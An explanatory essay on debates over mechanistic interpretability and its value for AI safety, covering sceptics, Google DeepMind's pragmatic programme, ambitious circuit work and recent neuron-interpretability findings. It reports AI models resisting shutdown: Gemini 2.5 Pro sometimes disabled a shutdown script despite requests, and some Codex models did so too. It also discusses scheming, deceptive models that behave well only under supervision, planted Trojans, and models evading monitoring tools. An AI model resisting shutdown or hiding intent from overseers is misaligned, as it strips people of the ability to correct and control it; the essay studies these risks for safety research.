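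Christopher Potts, who studies language models at Stanford, defends the field's record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He points out that two researchers used a new interpretability method in 2013 to find a record-setting image classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, circuits that continue a repeated pattern, led to better designs for some of the transformer's rivals. He also credits close study of how transformers track word order with helping them handle very long texts. These benefits are real, but they mostly made models more capable. Potts also counts informal analysis as interpretability, a definition so broad that the field could claim some credit for almost any improvement.

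Potts concedes that in August 2025 he still had no success story for interpretability in safety. Ho used ChatGPT's flattery problem of April 2025 to show why developers need interpretability tools, but Potts draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. People noticed the flattery in the model's behaviour, found the causes through ordinary analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit. Potts writes that if interpretability had played a meaningful part, he would have been convinced that it could help with safety.

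Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is still too strong. Their list leaves out the chess concepts that researchers drew from AlphaZero and taught to human players, and it predates the activation verbalisers of 2026. But the record is a reason to discount early enthusiasm for any new method, including verbalisers, until it has worked on data and models that its inventors didn't choose.

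### Problems that suit the tools

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks these disappointments recur because researchers test their tools on problems that suit the tools. He made this argument in a 2023 series of blog posts, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). Researchers study tasks such as modular addition, for which a person could write a short program, and this makes it easy to guess what the network is doing. But people use neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program, and the faults that matter will probably be in the networks that do those tasks. Researchers also pick the clearest neurons out of thousands and spend hours explaining them by hand.

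Casper wants researchers to compare their tools with the alternatives on useful tasks. One group tested whether feature visualisations helped people predict a neuron's response, and found that ordinary example images helped more. Casper also worked on a benchmark in which experimenters plant a "Trojan", a hidden trigger that makes a network misbehave, and test whether a tool helps people find it. Because they planted the trigger, the experimenters know the right answer, which they don't in most interpretability studies.

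One can reply that science often starts with simple cases. Geneticists learned a great deal about human inheritance from peas and fruit flies. Casper agrees that exploratory work is valuable, but he complains that it makes up most of the field's output even though researchers justify the work by its benefits for safety.

In May 2024 he made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on SAEs would achieve, giving each a probability. By his count the paper achieved three, which were the only ones he had given more than 50%. But his probabilities added up to about 3.7, so the paper achieved less overall than he expected. In particular, it didn't show that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could. He began to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability work was partly "safety washing", research that makes a company look responsible without making its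 models safer.

Later that year Casper was more hopeful. He judged that the AlphaZero chess project had just about shown that interpretability could do something useful that was hard to do in another way. A prediction market gave a 63% chance that SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year, and he thought this was too low. Google DeepMind announced its disappointing results with SAEs the following March, so Casper, one of the field's best-known critics, may have been too optimistic, at least about SAEs. He hasn't given up on the field, and he co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' list of open problems.

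### Searching for deception

Segerie's broader post goes through Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI and rejects nearly all of them. His general rule is that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. If Google DeepMind announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, he would expect it to have done so mostly through ordinary prompting.

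He thinks enumerative safety fails even if somebody completes the list of features. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at spotting guns. Like Nanda, he also worries about combinations of features, since an ability such as hacking can consist of many features that are harmless by themselves.

He also quotes a subtler point from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. A model that would seize power given the chance need not be planning to do so, just as a robot that cleans factories need not be planning for life in the jungle. It might behave well under supervision because this is usually a good way to gain influence. There would then be no deceptive thought for Amodei's scan to find. Developers could still look for the condition that the good behaviour depends on, such as the model's awareness of supervision, but this helps only if they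 guess the right condition. Probes for evaluation awareness attempt something close to this.

Other sceptics worry that a network could encrypt its intentions so well that no method would reveal them. Dmitry accepts that such networks are possible in principle, but doubts that training produces them. Similarly, no general method can check every possible program, but programmers have formally verified versions of important software such as the core of Linux.

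Segerie's alternative was to keep models reasoning in plain English and have people or other programs read the reasoning. When he reviewed his post around the start of 2025, he still thought this was good advice. He now saw more chance of progress in interpretability, mainly because SAEs had worked better than he expected. He no longer thought detecting deception with interpretability was out of reach, though he thought it was much simpler to do without it. He also largely withdrew a warning that the research would do harm by making models more capable. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. The later Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosis may be an example, but this is unproven.

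### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start with the behaviour of the whole model. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers choose a high-level property such as honesty, find the pattern across many neurons that goes with it, and then strengthen or suppress that pattern. They note that a model often behaves much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that its overall organisation matters more than any single part. They add that Amodei's comparison with an MRI scan fits their approach better than his, because a real scan shows which areas of a brain are active and doesn't trace thoughts neuron by neuron. Hendrycks has a professional stake in the method, which he helped to develop. He says that he and his colleagues have used it to make models more honest, harder to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects.

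But representation engineering also reads and changes activations. The honesty pattern is a direction, like the cat direction used earlier to explain probes and steering, and many optimists would count representation engineering's successes as their own. The dispute is partly about which methods count as interpretability. For example, Segerie cites the filter that blocks unwanted pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion as evidence that industry ignores interpretability. The filter compares the numbers a network uses to represent a picture with those for a list of forbidden concepts, and blocks the picture if any match is too close. Segerie thinks this is embarrassingly crude, but it works much like a linear probe and was used in a real product.

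The two sides still disagree about whether anyone needs to know how the smaller parts of a network produce such a pattern. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) says he wants to know a model's goals and beliefs, and cares how it does modular addition only if the answer helps with that. An advantage of the bottom-up approach is that it might turn up a property nobody thought to look for, which a top-down search for a chosen property, such as honesty, would miss.

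### What else the researchers could do

Even if interpretability pays off one day, its researchers might do more good by improving behavioural tests, monitoring or training. Segerie was struck by how many newcomers to AI safety chose interpretability. At the end of an AI safety training course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability, and one organiser's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as its other hackathons. He wanted more newcomers to build tests for dangerous abilities, attack models' safety filters, or work on regulation.

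His figures are for beginners, and he was less confident that too many senior researchers were in the field. If Ho's guess of fewer than 150 full-time researchers is right, moving half of them would add fewer than 75 people to other work, and some would be worse at their new jobs. One commenter on Segerie's post objected that he had listed his alternatives without really arguing that they were more valuable. Another replied that the way to make models safe by design, as Segerie wants, is to understand what goes on inside them.

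The argument is stronger for the period up to the end of 2028 than for the long run, and Potts, who loves the field, nearly concedes this. If his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a particular model, he would rely in the near term mainly on large, varied teams of people and AIs attacking it. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise. That breakdown may not be far off, since a model that recognises a test can behave differently in it.

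## The pragmatists: partial understanding, tested on practical tasks

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to work out how whole networks compute their outputs. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* opens with a model that had learned to recognise tests, which makes behavioural testing look unreliable. Anthropic's researchers had partly solved this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting a single direction from the model's activations, while understanding very little else about the model. The team concluded that partial understanding can be enough, and that researchers should judge it by what they can do with it.

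The change came partly from disappointment with the ambitious work, including the team's own. SAEs still reconstruct activations with large errors. When researchers disable one component of a network, others often compensate, so the experiment gives a false picture of what the component was doing. The newest models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools before they answer, which leaves far more to trace than the choice of a single word. The team guesses that a network contains some fairly clear structure, which accounts for the main influences on its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. It thinks the successes so far have come from the clear part. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in the summer of 2025, reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead".

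Newer models are also more worth studying because they show hints of scheming (secretly working against their developers) that earlier ones didn't. The team thinks there is a real chance that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, will arrive within two to five years, and it wants results soon enough to be useful.

### From a North Star to a proxy task

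Each focused project starts from what the team calls a North Star, a goal that would make advanced AI safer if reached. Researchers usually can't test it directly because it concerns models that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in they can attempt on today's models. A proxy is good enough if succeeding at it would change their minds about how close the goal is.

One of the team's examples has as its North Star the ability to tell whether a model that seems to be working against people really is, or whether there is an innocent explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, where it ran a command to get each new problem. Its instructions warned that this command would at some point trigger a shutdown before it had finished. The model could reach the script that controlled the shutdown, and sometimes it disabled the script, even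 after an explicit request to let the shutdown happen. The researchers then took these steps:

1. They read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. This suggested that the model was confused. It couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and sometimes it put the problems first.
2. They drew a prediction from this. If confusion was the cause, a clearer instruction should end the resistance.
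3. They added a line to the prompt giving shutdown absolute precedence over the maths. The model then complied every time.
4. They stopped, because they had their answer.

This is decent evidence, though it doesn't quite rule out a weak preference for staying on, since a firm order might override that too. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda's team couldn't look inside those models, so it could only speculate that models trained for programming treat a shutdown script as another problem to solve.

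The example also illustrates the team's rule of starting with the simplest method. Researchers should try prompting, reading the chain of thought, probes and steering before they build anything complicated, partly because a quick method gives more information per hour and partly because nobody will use a complicated one in a real product. The rule comes partly from the team's work on SAEs, which became informative only once the team tried SAEs on practical tasks.

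But the shutdown case is hard to count as a success for interpretability, because the researchers solved it without looking at any activations. The team accepts that much of its programme isn't mechanistic interpretability and says that the label doesn't matter, which is fair for its own purposes. If the programme succeeds mainly through careful prompting, though, its success will show that interpretability researchers are useful without showing that their interpretability methods are.

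### Curiosity with a deadline

Some projects start from curiosity instead. For these, the team recommends exploring a setting that is likely to matter, such as models trained to reason at length, for a period fixed in advance (the team aims for two weeks). Researchers must then find an objective test of what they think they have learned, and if they can't, they should normally move on. The test shouldn't rely on interpretability's own vocabulary. For example, showing that a direction makes blackmail more likely is better evidence than showing that an SAE feature looks as if it represents something.

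In one such project, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two made mostly similar predictions, differing mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model backtracks to an earlier step. When the researchers supplied the "Wait" themselves, the base model was decent at continuing. Training may therefore have mainly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, the researchers had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

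Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which produced the Sonnet result, works more loosely. It finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. The Sonnet work began when the group wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards treating its situation as real use. Another project started from the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and the group worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction that seemed to correspond to the character. Google DeepMind attributes the group's success to good judgement and early access to new models, in which there is nearly always something to find. That seems plausible, but the programme's leading example then came from people who don't follow its rules, and a strict two-week limit might have ended the assistant project.

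A proxy task can also stop measuring what researchers care about. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss a model that lies more carefully. For this reason, the team tells researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxies. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, objects that the team never explains how a researcher would notice that a proxy had silently failed. There may be no general answer, because noticing requires an independent way to check the real goal, and researchers use proxies because they lack one.

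### Why Nanda expects no guarantee

Nanda had made a separate argument in May 2025, shortly after Amodei's essay. Many people, once including Nanda, reason that interpretability offers a highly reliable check because a deceptive model can fake what it writes, but faking what it thinks would be much harder. He now thinks this reasoning judges behavioural tests more strictly than interpretability. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he doubts that current kinds of research, whether they use interpretability or anything else, will achieve this for AI far more capable than people.

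Interpretability tools miss features, and people misread some of the features they do find. Researchers also have no known correct explanations to check theirs against. Nanda guesses that deception is in the part of a network that is clear, but he can't rule out that it's in the messy part. Failing to find deception is also weak evidence that a model isn't deceptive, because nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough. Researchers will need help from other AIs to study large models, and those AIs will add their own mistakes. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that researchers' tools can't interpret it. Nanda isn't very confident in this forecast, mainly because there are a huge number of AI researchers, who might discover something he can't foresee.

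Hendrycks and Hiscott use some of the same points to argue for spending less on the field. Nanda instead wants interpretability as one of several safeguards with different weaknesses. Suppose that behavioural tests miss one deceptive model in ten, and that a probe misses half of all deceptive models. Together they miss only 5% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if the probe misses every model that the tests miss. Even with independent failures, it would take seven such probes to get below 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an unreliable tool can be well worth having without providing anything close to a guarantee. Independence is also hard to expect when a model is trying to hide, since whatever gets it past one safeguard may help it get past the next.

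Because probes take so little computing power, a developer could run one all the time and pass suspicious cases to a more expensive check, such as a second model that reads the chain of thought. Steering could make a model treat a test as real. Interpretability could also help to explain alarming incidents, an idea that Google DeepMind develops in a companion post to the December announcement. If a model introduces a security hole into important code, developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused, because each requires a different response. They only have to explain one act, not prove that the model is safe everywhere. The pragmatists have in effect accepted the sceptics' objection to using interpretability to rule faults out, but they still aim to explain faults that have already appeared.

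Nanda would probably choose reading the chain of thought over interpretability for the first dangerous systems. But his team expects developers to move eventually to models that reason in lists of numbers, which carry much more information than words. Researchers would then have no written reasoning to read and would need a way to translate the numbers into language.

### The case for full understanding

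Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the December announcement four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to looking for a bug by adding lines that print values. Each run reveals a little, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger, which lets programmers inspect the running program, often reveals at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, and that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

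Gao also rejects the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers can use it to predict when the feature will be active, put the predicted values into the running model, and see whether the model performs as well as before. To test a circuit, they can replace everything outside it with average values and see whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. Gao sees this as room for improvement, though a sceptic could see it as evidence that the field has achieved little.

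As evidence of progress, Gao compares newer circuits with the 2022 "Mary" and "John" circuit that Segerie discussed. The 2022 circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involves over 1,500 of them. Gao and his colleagues have since trained models with very few connections, in which behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they built these models to be readable, and Gao only guesses that the techniques will extend to existing ones. Even in the new models, a random neuron is generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao hopes to reach a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and to use it to learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

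One commenter on Gao's post doubts that a person could ever fully understand a model. To be certain of any answer about it, you would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns that answer, which requires understanding the whole network. The commenter also asks why Gao calls his approach ambitious rather than pragmatic if he would settle for answers that are merely much more robust than today's. Another commenter defends Gao by arguing that partial tools are limited, because models gradually learn to evade any tool that developers use to improve them, as Amodei warned, whereas understanding a fault would let developers correct its cause. This defender counts research as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. That is a reasonable standard for science, but it offers little to anyone who needs results by 2028.

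### Discoveries that nobody planned

In the comments under Google DeepMind's post, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing projects by their expected impact. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them. He thought that considering only plans with a ten-year payoff would have made things worse. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

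Shah and Ngo's disagreement narrowed as they went on. Shah thinks ordinary engineering could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps without anyone knowing beforehand that it had worked. Ngo accepts that it might work, but calls this getting lucky and wants research that would let people know in advance. Nanda's argument about reliability suggests nobody will have such knowledge soon, but Ngo could accept that and still think it a bad reason to stop looking.

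Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered Nanda with the history of Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, a practical product. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker combined lenses into a spyglass, and the next year Galileo built a much better one, which impressed the Venetian senate because it showed distant ships hours early. Then he pointed it at the sky, which had no such practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had long wrestled with questions about the heavens and hoped to shed light on them. Bau agreed and revised the story.

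In the revised version, Galileo resembles the kind of explorer Nanda's team recommends, with a question in mind and a promising place to look. He also depended on an instrument that came out of the spectacle trade. The story is a good argument for doing both kinds of research, and the team wants both. The disagreement is about proportions, since the team thinks too many researchers already follow their curiosity because they enjoy it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability. If Ho's guess about the size of the whole field is right, that is already at least a fifth of it, although the review defines the category so loosely that it includes Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers.

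### Two scoreboards

The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), thinks the pragmatic compromise undermines itself. People can judge interpretability by whether it teaches them something true about a model or by whether it improves a chosen measure, such as the rate of deception. Pragmatists care about both in theory, but yogesh expects the second to crowd out the first in practice, because a better score is easier to recognise than a better understanding. Working with activations takes extra effort, and the results still have to compete with black-box baselines that avoid it. The research that survives will therefore be whatever beat the baseline, whether or not it explained anything.

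Activation verbalisers are the main example. They can't show which part of an activation led to a description, so they don't explain a mechanism. They can also describe reasoning that isn't there, which may make them poor monitors. Dismissing them for these faults would be too harsh, since a false lead does little harm if researchers check it, as they did with the language-switching fault in Claude Opus 4.6. From a developer's point of view, it is also odd to complain that interpretability has to justify its extra effort, because that effort is real.

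The point about selection is stronger. A method that needs five years to mature will lose to prompting in its first year, and researchers who follow the scores will drop it. The team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers who claimed that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests could predict that removing it would make the model comply. Such a prediction only has to be one that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong; it doesn't have to beat a baseline. Understanding would then still count in judging a project, provided that the people who decide which projects continue give it as much weight as a win over a baseline.

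### What each side should expect by the end of 2028

If the pragmatists are right, developers will use probes and steering more routinely over the next two years, and will explain some alarming incidents well enough to settle whether a model was scheming. Simple methods will produce most of these results. Nobody will be able to certify that a leading model is free of deception, and the pragmatists won't count that as a failure.

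Gao expects a lot of progress on small models in the next few years. If he is right, methods will begin to pass tests that every method now fails, and an interpretable GPT-1 will exist or seem close. The developers of the largest models might still have gained nothing from this progress. Ngo's and Bau's arguments imply that important discoveries will come from work with no practical aim, but give no reason to expect them by a particular date. If yogesh is right, methods that nobody can explain will improve safety scores, while slower lines of research lose staff.

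Two years may be long enough to test Gao's warning that a fix nobody understands can fail without notice. Developers could derive an evaluation-awareness direction the same way for each new model and check whether removing it still works. If it works across several generations, the lack of a deeper explanation will matter less than Gao fears. The pragmatists will need some of the understanding they considered unnecessary if the fix suddenly stops working and nobody can explain why.

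## How much of a very large network can be understood today?

Gao hopes for a fully interpretable GPT-1, which is tiny compared with the models people use now. In much larger networks, researchers have tried listing the features, tracing the computation behind single answers and, most recently, reading the neurons directly. Each approach has produced striking examples, but it is hard to say what share of a network they cover, because researchers' estimates range from about 90% to less than 0.01% and measure different things.

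### Thirty million features

Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024, seven months after Bricken and colleagues' work on a 512-neuron model. The researchers trained SAEs on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet and found the roughly 30 million features that Amodei later cited, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held this feature at a very high value, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge and sometimes claimed to be the bridge.

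This was a clean test of a single feature. If the direction had merely correlated with mentions of the bridge, turning it up would be unlikely to have had such a specific effect. But the test doesn't show how the other 30 million features would do, or how many more the SAE missed. Zvi reports that the SAEs' errors fell as Anthropic used more computing power to train them, but on a logarithmic scale. Each further improvement of the same size therefore takes several times as much computing power as the one before.

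The remaining error is a serious problem for anyone looking for hidden faults. In the earlier example, a cat direction (0.8, 0, 0.35) and a kitchen direction (0.1, 0.7, 0) add up to (0.9, 0.7, 0.35). Suppose the model also weakly represents that someone is testing it, which adds 0.1 to the third neuron and makes the activation (0.9, 0.7, 0.45). An SAE that reports only "cat" and "kitchen" misses (0, 0, 0.1). That is about 0.7% of the activation's squared length, and real SAEs miss considerably more. This SAE would score very well on the usual measure despite missing the information a safety team wanted.

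The list of features also depends on how researchers make it. As Sharkey and colleagues noted, an SAE's features vary with its training data. Some variation is to be expected, because many dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well. One dictionary may have a single feature for cats where another has separate features for kittens and lions. Both could be useful, but neither would be the complete and definitive list that enumerative safety needs.

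Researchers have also trained SAEs on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the usual overall scores often don't show whether an SAE's features come from learned computation. One possible reason is that text itself consists of many rare things mixed together, and even a random network preserves much of this structure. Some features of trained models clearly reflect something the model has learned, but a good average score isn't enough to establish that.

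### One answer at a time

Circuit tracing tries to explain one answer rather than the whole model. It uses a replacement model made of cross-layer transcoders, networks whose features read from one layer and can also write to later ones. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a test of these transcoders on GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete a text with a number greater than an earlier one. Researchers already knew which circuit the model uses for this task, which makes it a sensible check of the method, but the test can't establish how often the method would work on an unfamiliar prompt in a model the size of Claude.

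Famous successes such as the Dallas example can't establish this either, because researchers naturally write up the graphs they can read.

OpenAI has tried to make the problem easier by training more readable models, the ones with very few connections that Gao described. They are evidence that networks don't have to be as tangled as the ones in use. But a developer who wants to understand an existing model would have to train a different one and hope that it works in a similar way.

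Other researchers have gone back to studying the neurons of ordinary models. In one experiment, about a hundred neurons were enough to control how a model handled subject-verb agreement. In another, small sets of neurons carried out the step from a city to its state, as in the Dallas example, and changing them changed the model's answer. Neither experiment needed a replacement model. These results raise the question of whether the field gave up on neurons too early.

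### The cat-and-car neuron again

Anthropic (2023) concluded from the 512-neuron model that the neuron isn't a natural unit for people to understand. The best-known evidence for this came from 2020, when Cammarata and Olah presented a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014, as a clear example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things, in this case cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now says that they misread the neuron.

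He looked again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asked what single thing might connect them. It seemed obvious almost at once that the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. According to Hindustan Times, it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

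Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the new version makes clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. The revision is sensible because the old description was right about when the neuron fires, and the new one explains why. It also covers pool tables, which nobody would have predicted from "cats and cars". But people who try hard enough can find something in common between almost any two pictures, so the pictures that fail to activate the neuron are better evidence for the V-shape explanation than the ones that prompted it.

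The other famous example was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in the same network in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if it were being stored there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, so the network wasn't storing anything. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

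Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 made sense when researchers first studied them. Cammarata blames the network's design, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made those layers look even worse. In a new experiment, he retrained the network with more recent design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

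He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, rather than combining unrelated things. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition had caused the mess, one would expect the smallest versions to pack unrelated things together, because they have the least room.

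This is better evidence than the V shape, because he changed the network and the two theories predicted different results. It still relies on his own judgement of what is easy to interpret. Images also help, since anyone can notice a V in a page of pictures, whereas language models have neurons for things that are much harder to see at a glance.

### Branches or knots

Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation as an alternative to superposition for explaining why a neuron responds to several things. In superposition, the network puts things together because they rarely occur together, as with the five features in Elhage and colleagues' toy network. The choice is close to arbitrary, so knowing one thing a neuron responds to tells you almost nothing about the others. In recursive generalisation, a neuron learns one thing early in training and then extends to things that the network treats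 as similar. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In another example Zvi quotes from the essay, a neuron in a leading language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too. He concludes that people who call a neuron polysemantic are often describing the limits of their own explanation.

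If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them. But a series of small, reasonable steps can link very different inputs. Someone who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" would not guess that it also responds to "do it yourself". Until researchers have found all the branches, they may be no better at predicting what an orderly neuron responds to than a disorderly one.

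Superposition may also remain elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that features overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer's layers that contain its neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs to save space much more, and that overlapping features everywhere would cause too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh any benefit to the network. She adds that a method for splitting MLPs into separately working parts found fewer parts than neurons, whereas there should be more if the MLPs used superposition.

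Her view would reconcile Cammarata's findings with much of the older theory. It would also limit the findings' usefulness, because most probes, steering directions and activation verbalisers work on the residual stream, which clean neurons wouldn't make any easier to read. Even a perfect account of every neuron would also leave out the attention heads.

### What the 90% counts

Cammarata has done what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and that about 7% have two related functions. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

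A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The ReLU neurons described earlier have only one pole, because ReLU turns negative results into zero. Qwen and many other recent models use a different kind, in which the activation is the product of two numbers:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x) \times (u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, and g and u are two lists of weights. The first factor acts as a gate, which is open when g·x is well above zero, where SiLU leaves it almost unchanged, and closed when g·x is well below zero, where SiLU returns almost zero. If g·x is 2 and u·x is 3, the activation is about 5.3. If u·x is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3. If g·x falls to −5 while u·x stays at 3, the activation is only about −0.1. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w,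 by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A strong positive activation pushes the stream towards w, and a strong negative one pushes it in the opposite direction.

Studying the two poles separately is reasonable because they have opposite effects, but it makes the headline figure higher than it would be for whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and these poles are spread at random, only 81% of neurons have two such poles (0.9 × 0.9). Even in those neurons, the two poles might have quite different jobs. Cammarata's method would count such a neuron as two clean poles, while another researcher could fairly call it polysemantic.

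The figure also depends on how many of the weaker activations one includes. A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If one includes the weak responses, more of these neurons respond to several related things. Cammarata notes this and adds that the result also depends on what one views as "one thing", for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of poles weren't arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He would have preferred not to give a single score, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

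According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. More examples can't easily answer this objection, because both sides can agree on everything a neuron responds to and still disagree about whether it has a single meaning. A more decisive test would be whether someone who has only the short description can predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs.

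### From 1.7% to 70%

Press coverage of the essay often compared the new figures with one from 2023. That year, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that found only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. He now thinks that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 from the same model have one main meaning. Zvi warns that the 1.7% figure isn't directly comparable with Qwen's 90%, and it isn't directly comparable with the 70% figure either.

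The 2023 project used a language model to describe each neuron, then scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. A neuron with one clear meaning would therefore score badly if its description was poor. The recent count measures how many main meanings a neuron has, which makes a favourable result easier to get. It also uses much better AI tools.

The whole difference comes from the tools and the standard. GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2019, and random variation in a sample of 500 neurons would normally shift a result of 70% by no more than about four points. Nobody has measured the effects of the tools and the standard separately, but one could do so by having a current model write new descriptions and scoring them exactly as the project did in 2023.

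Comparing 1.7% with Qwen's 90% is harder still, because Qwen3-32B is a far larger and newer model, and the 90% is a share of poles. Another figure that Cammarata cites, from Bricken and colleagues' work, has much the same problem. On their scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron in the small model scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. This was a bad result, but the model had only one layer and 512 neurons, and may have had to use its neurons in ways that larger models don't.

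### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire's promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rather than the model in the audit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so it divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. Cammarata is a co-author of the paper, which doesn't repeat his 90% count but does include the kind of prediction test that his essay needed.

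Tigges and colleagues first tested how much of the network matters at any moment by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9% on average. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when they are strongly active, above about the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports Cammarata's choice to concentrate on strong activations, though the error could rise more on some rare kind of text.

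Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations into roles, based on what caused them and what later parts of the network did with them. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. Others had several, and the researchers say that some neurons are polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare role for tornadoes. Omitting that role does little harm to a general description of the neuron, but a developer worried about rare behaviour would care about such exceptions.

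Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The descriptions passed three kinds of test:

- Given a description, another model could tell whether a passage would activate the neuron with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It could also estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these estimates in place of a disabled neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
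- The descriptions were good enough to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. A random passage is unlikely to mention Colorado, so even a rough description would do well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The second is much more demanding and resembles the one Gao recommends. A result of 73% is impressive for a short description, but it means the description misses about a quarter of what the neuron contributes. A network uses thousands of neurons at once, so these losses could add up. The third is the most convincing, because someone who misunderstood what a neuron does would struggle to beat 10 billion tokens of real text.

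### Outside checks

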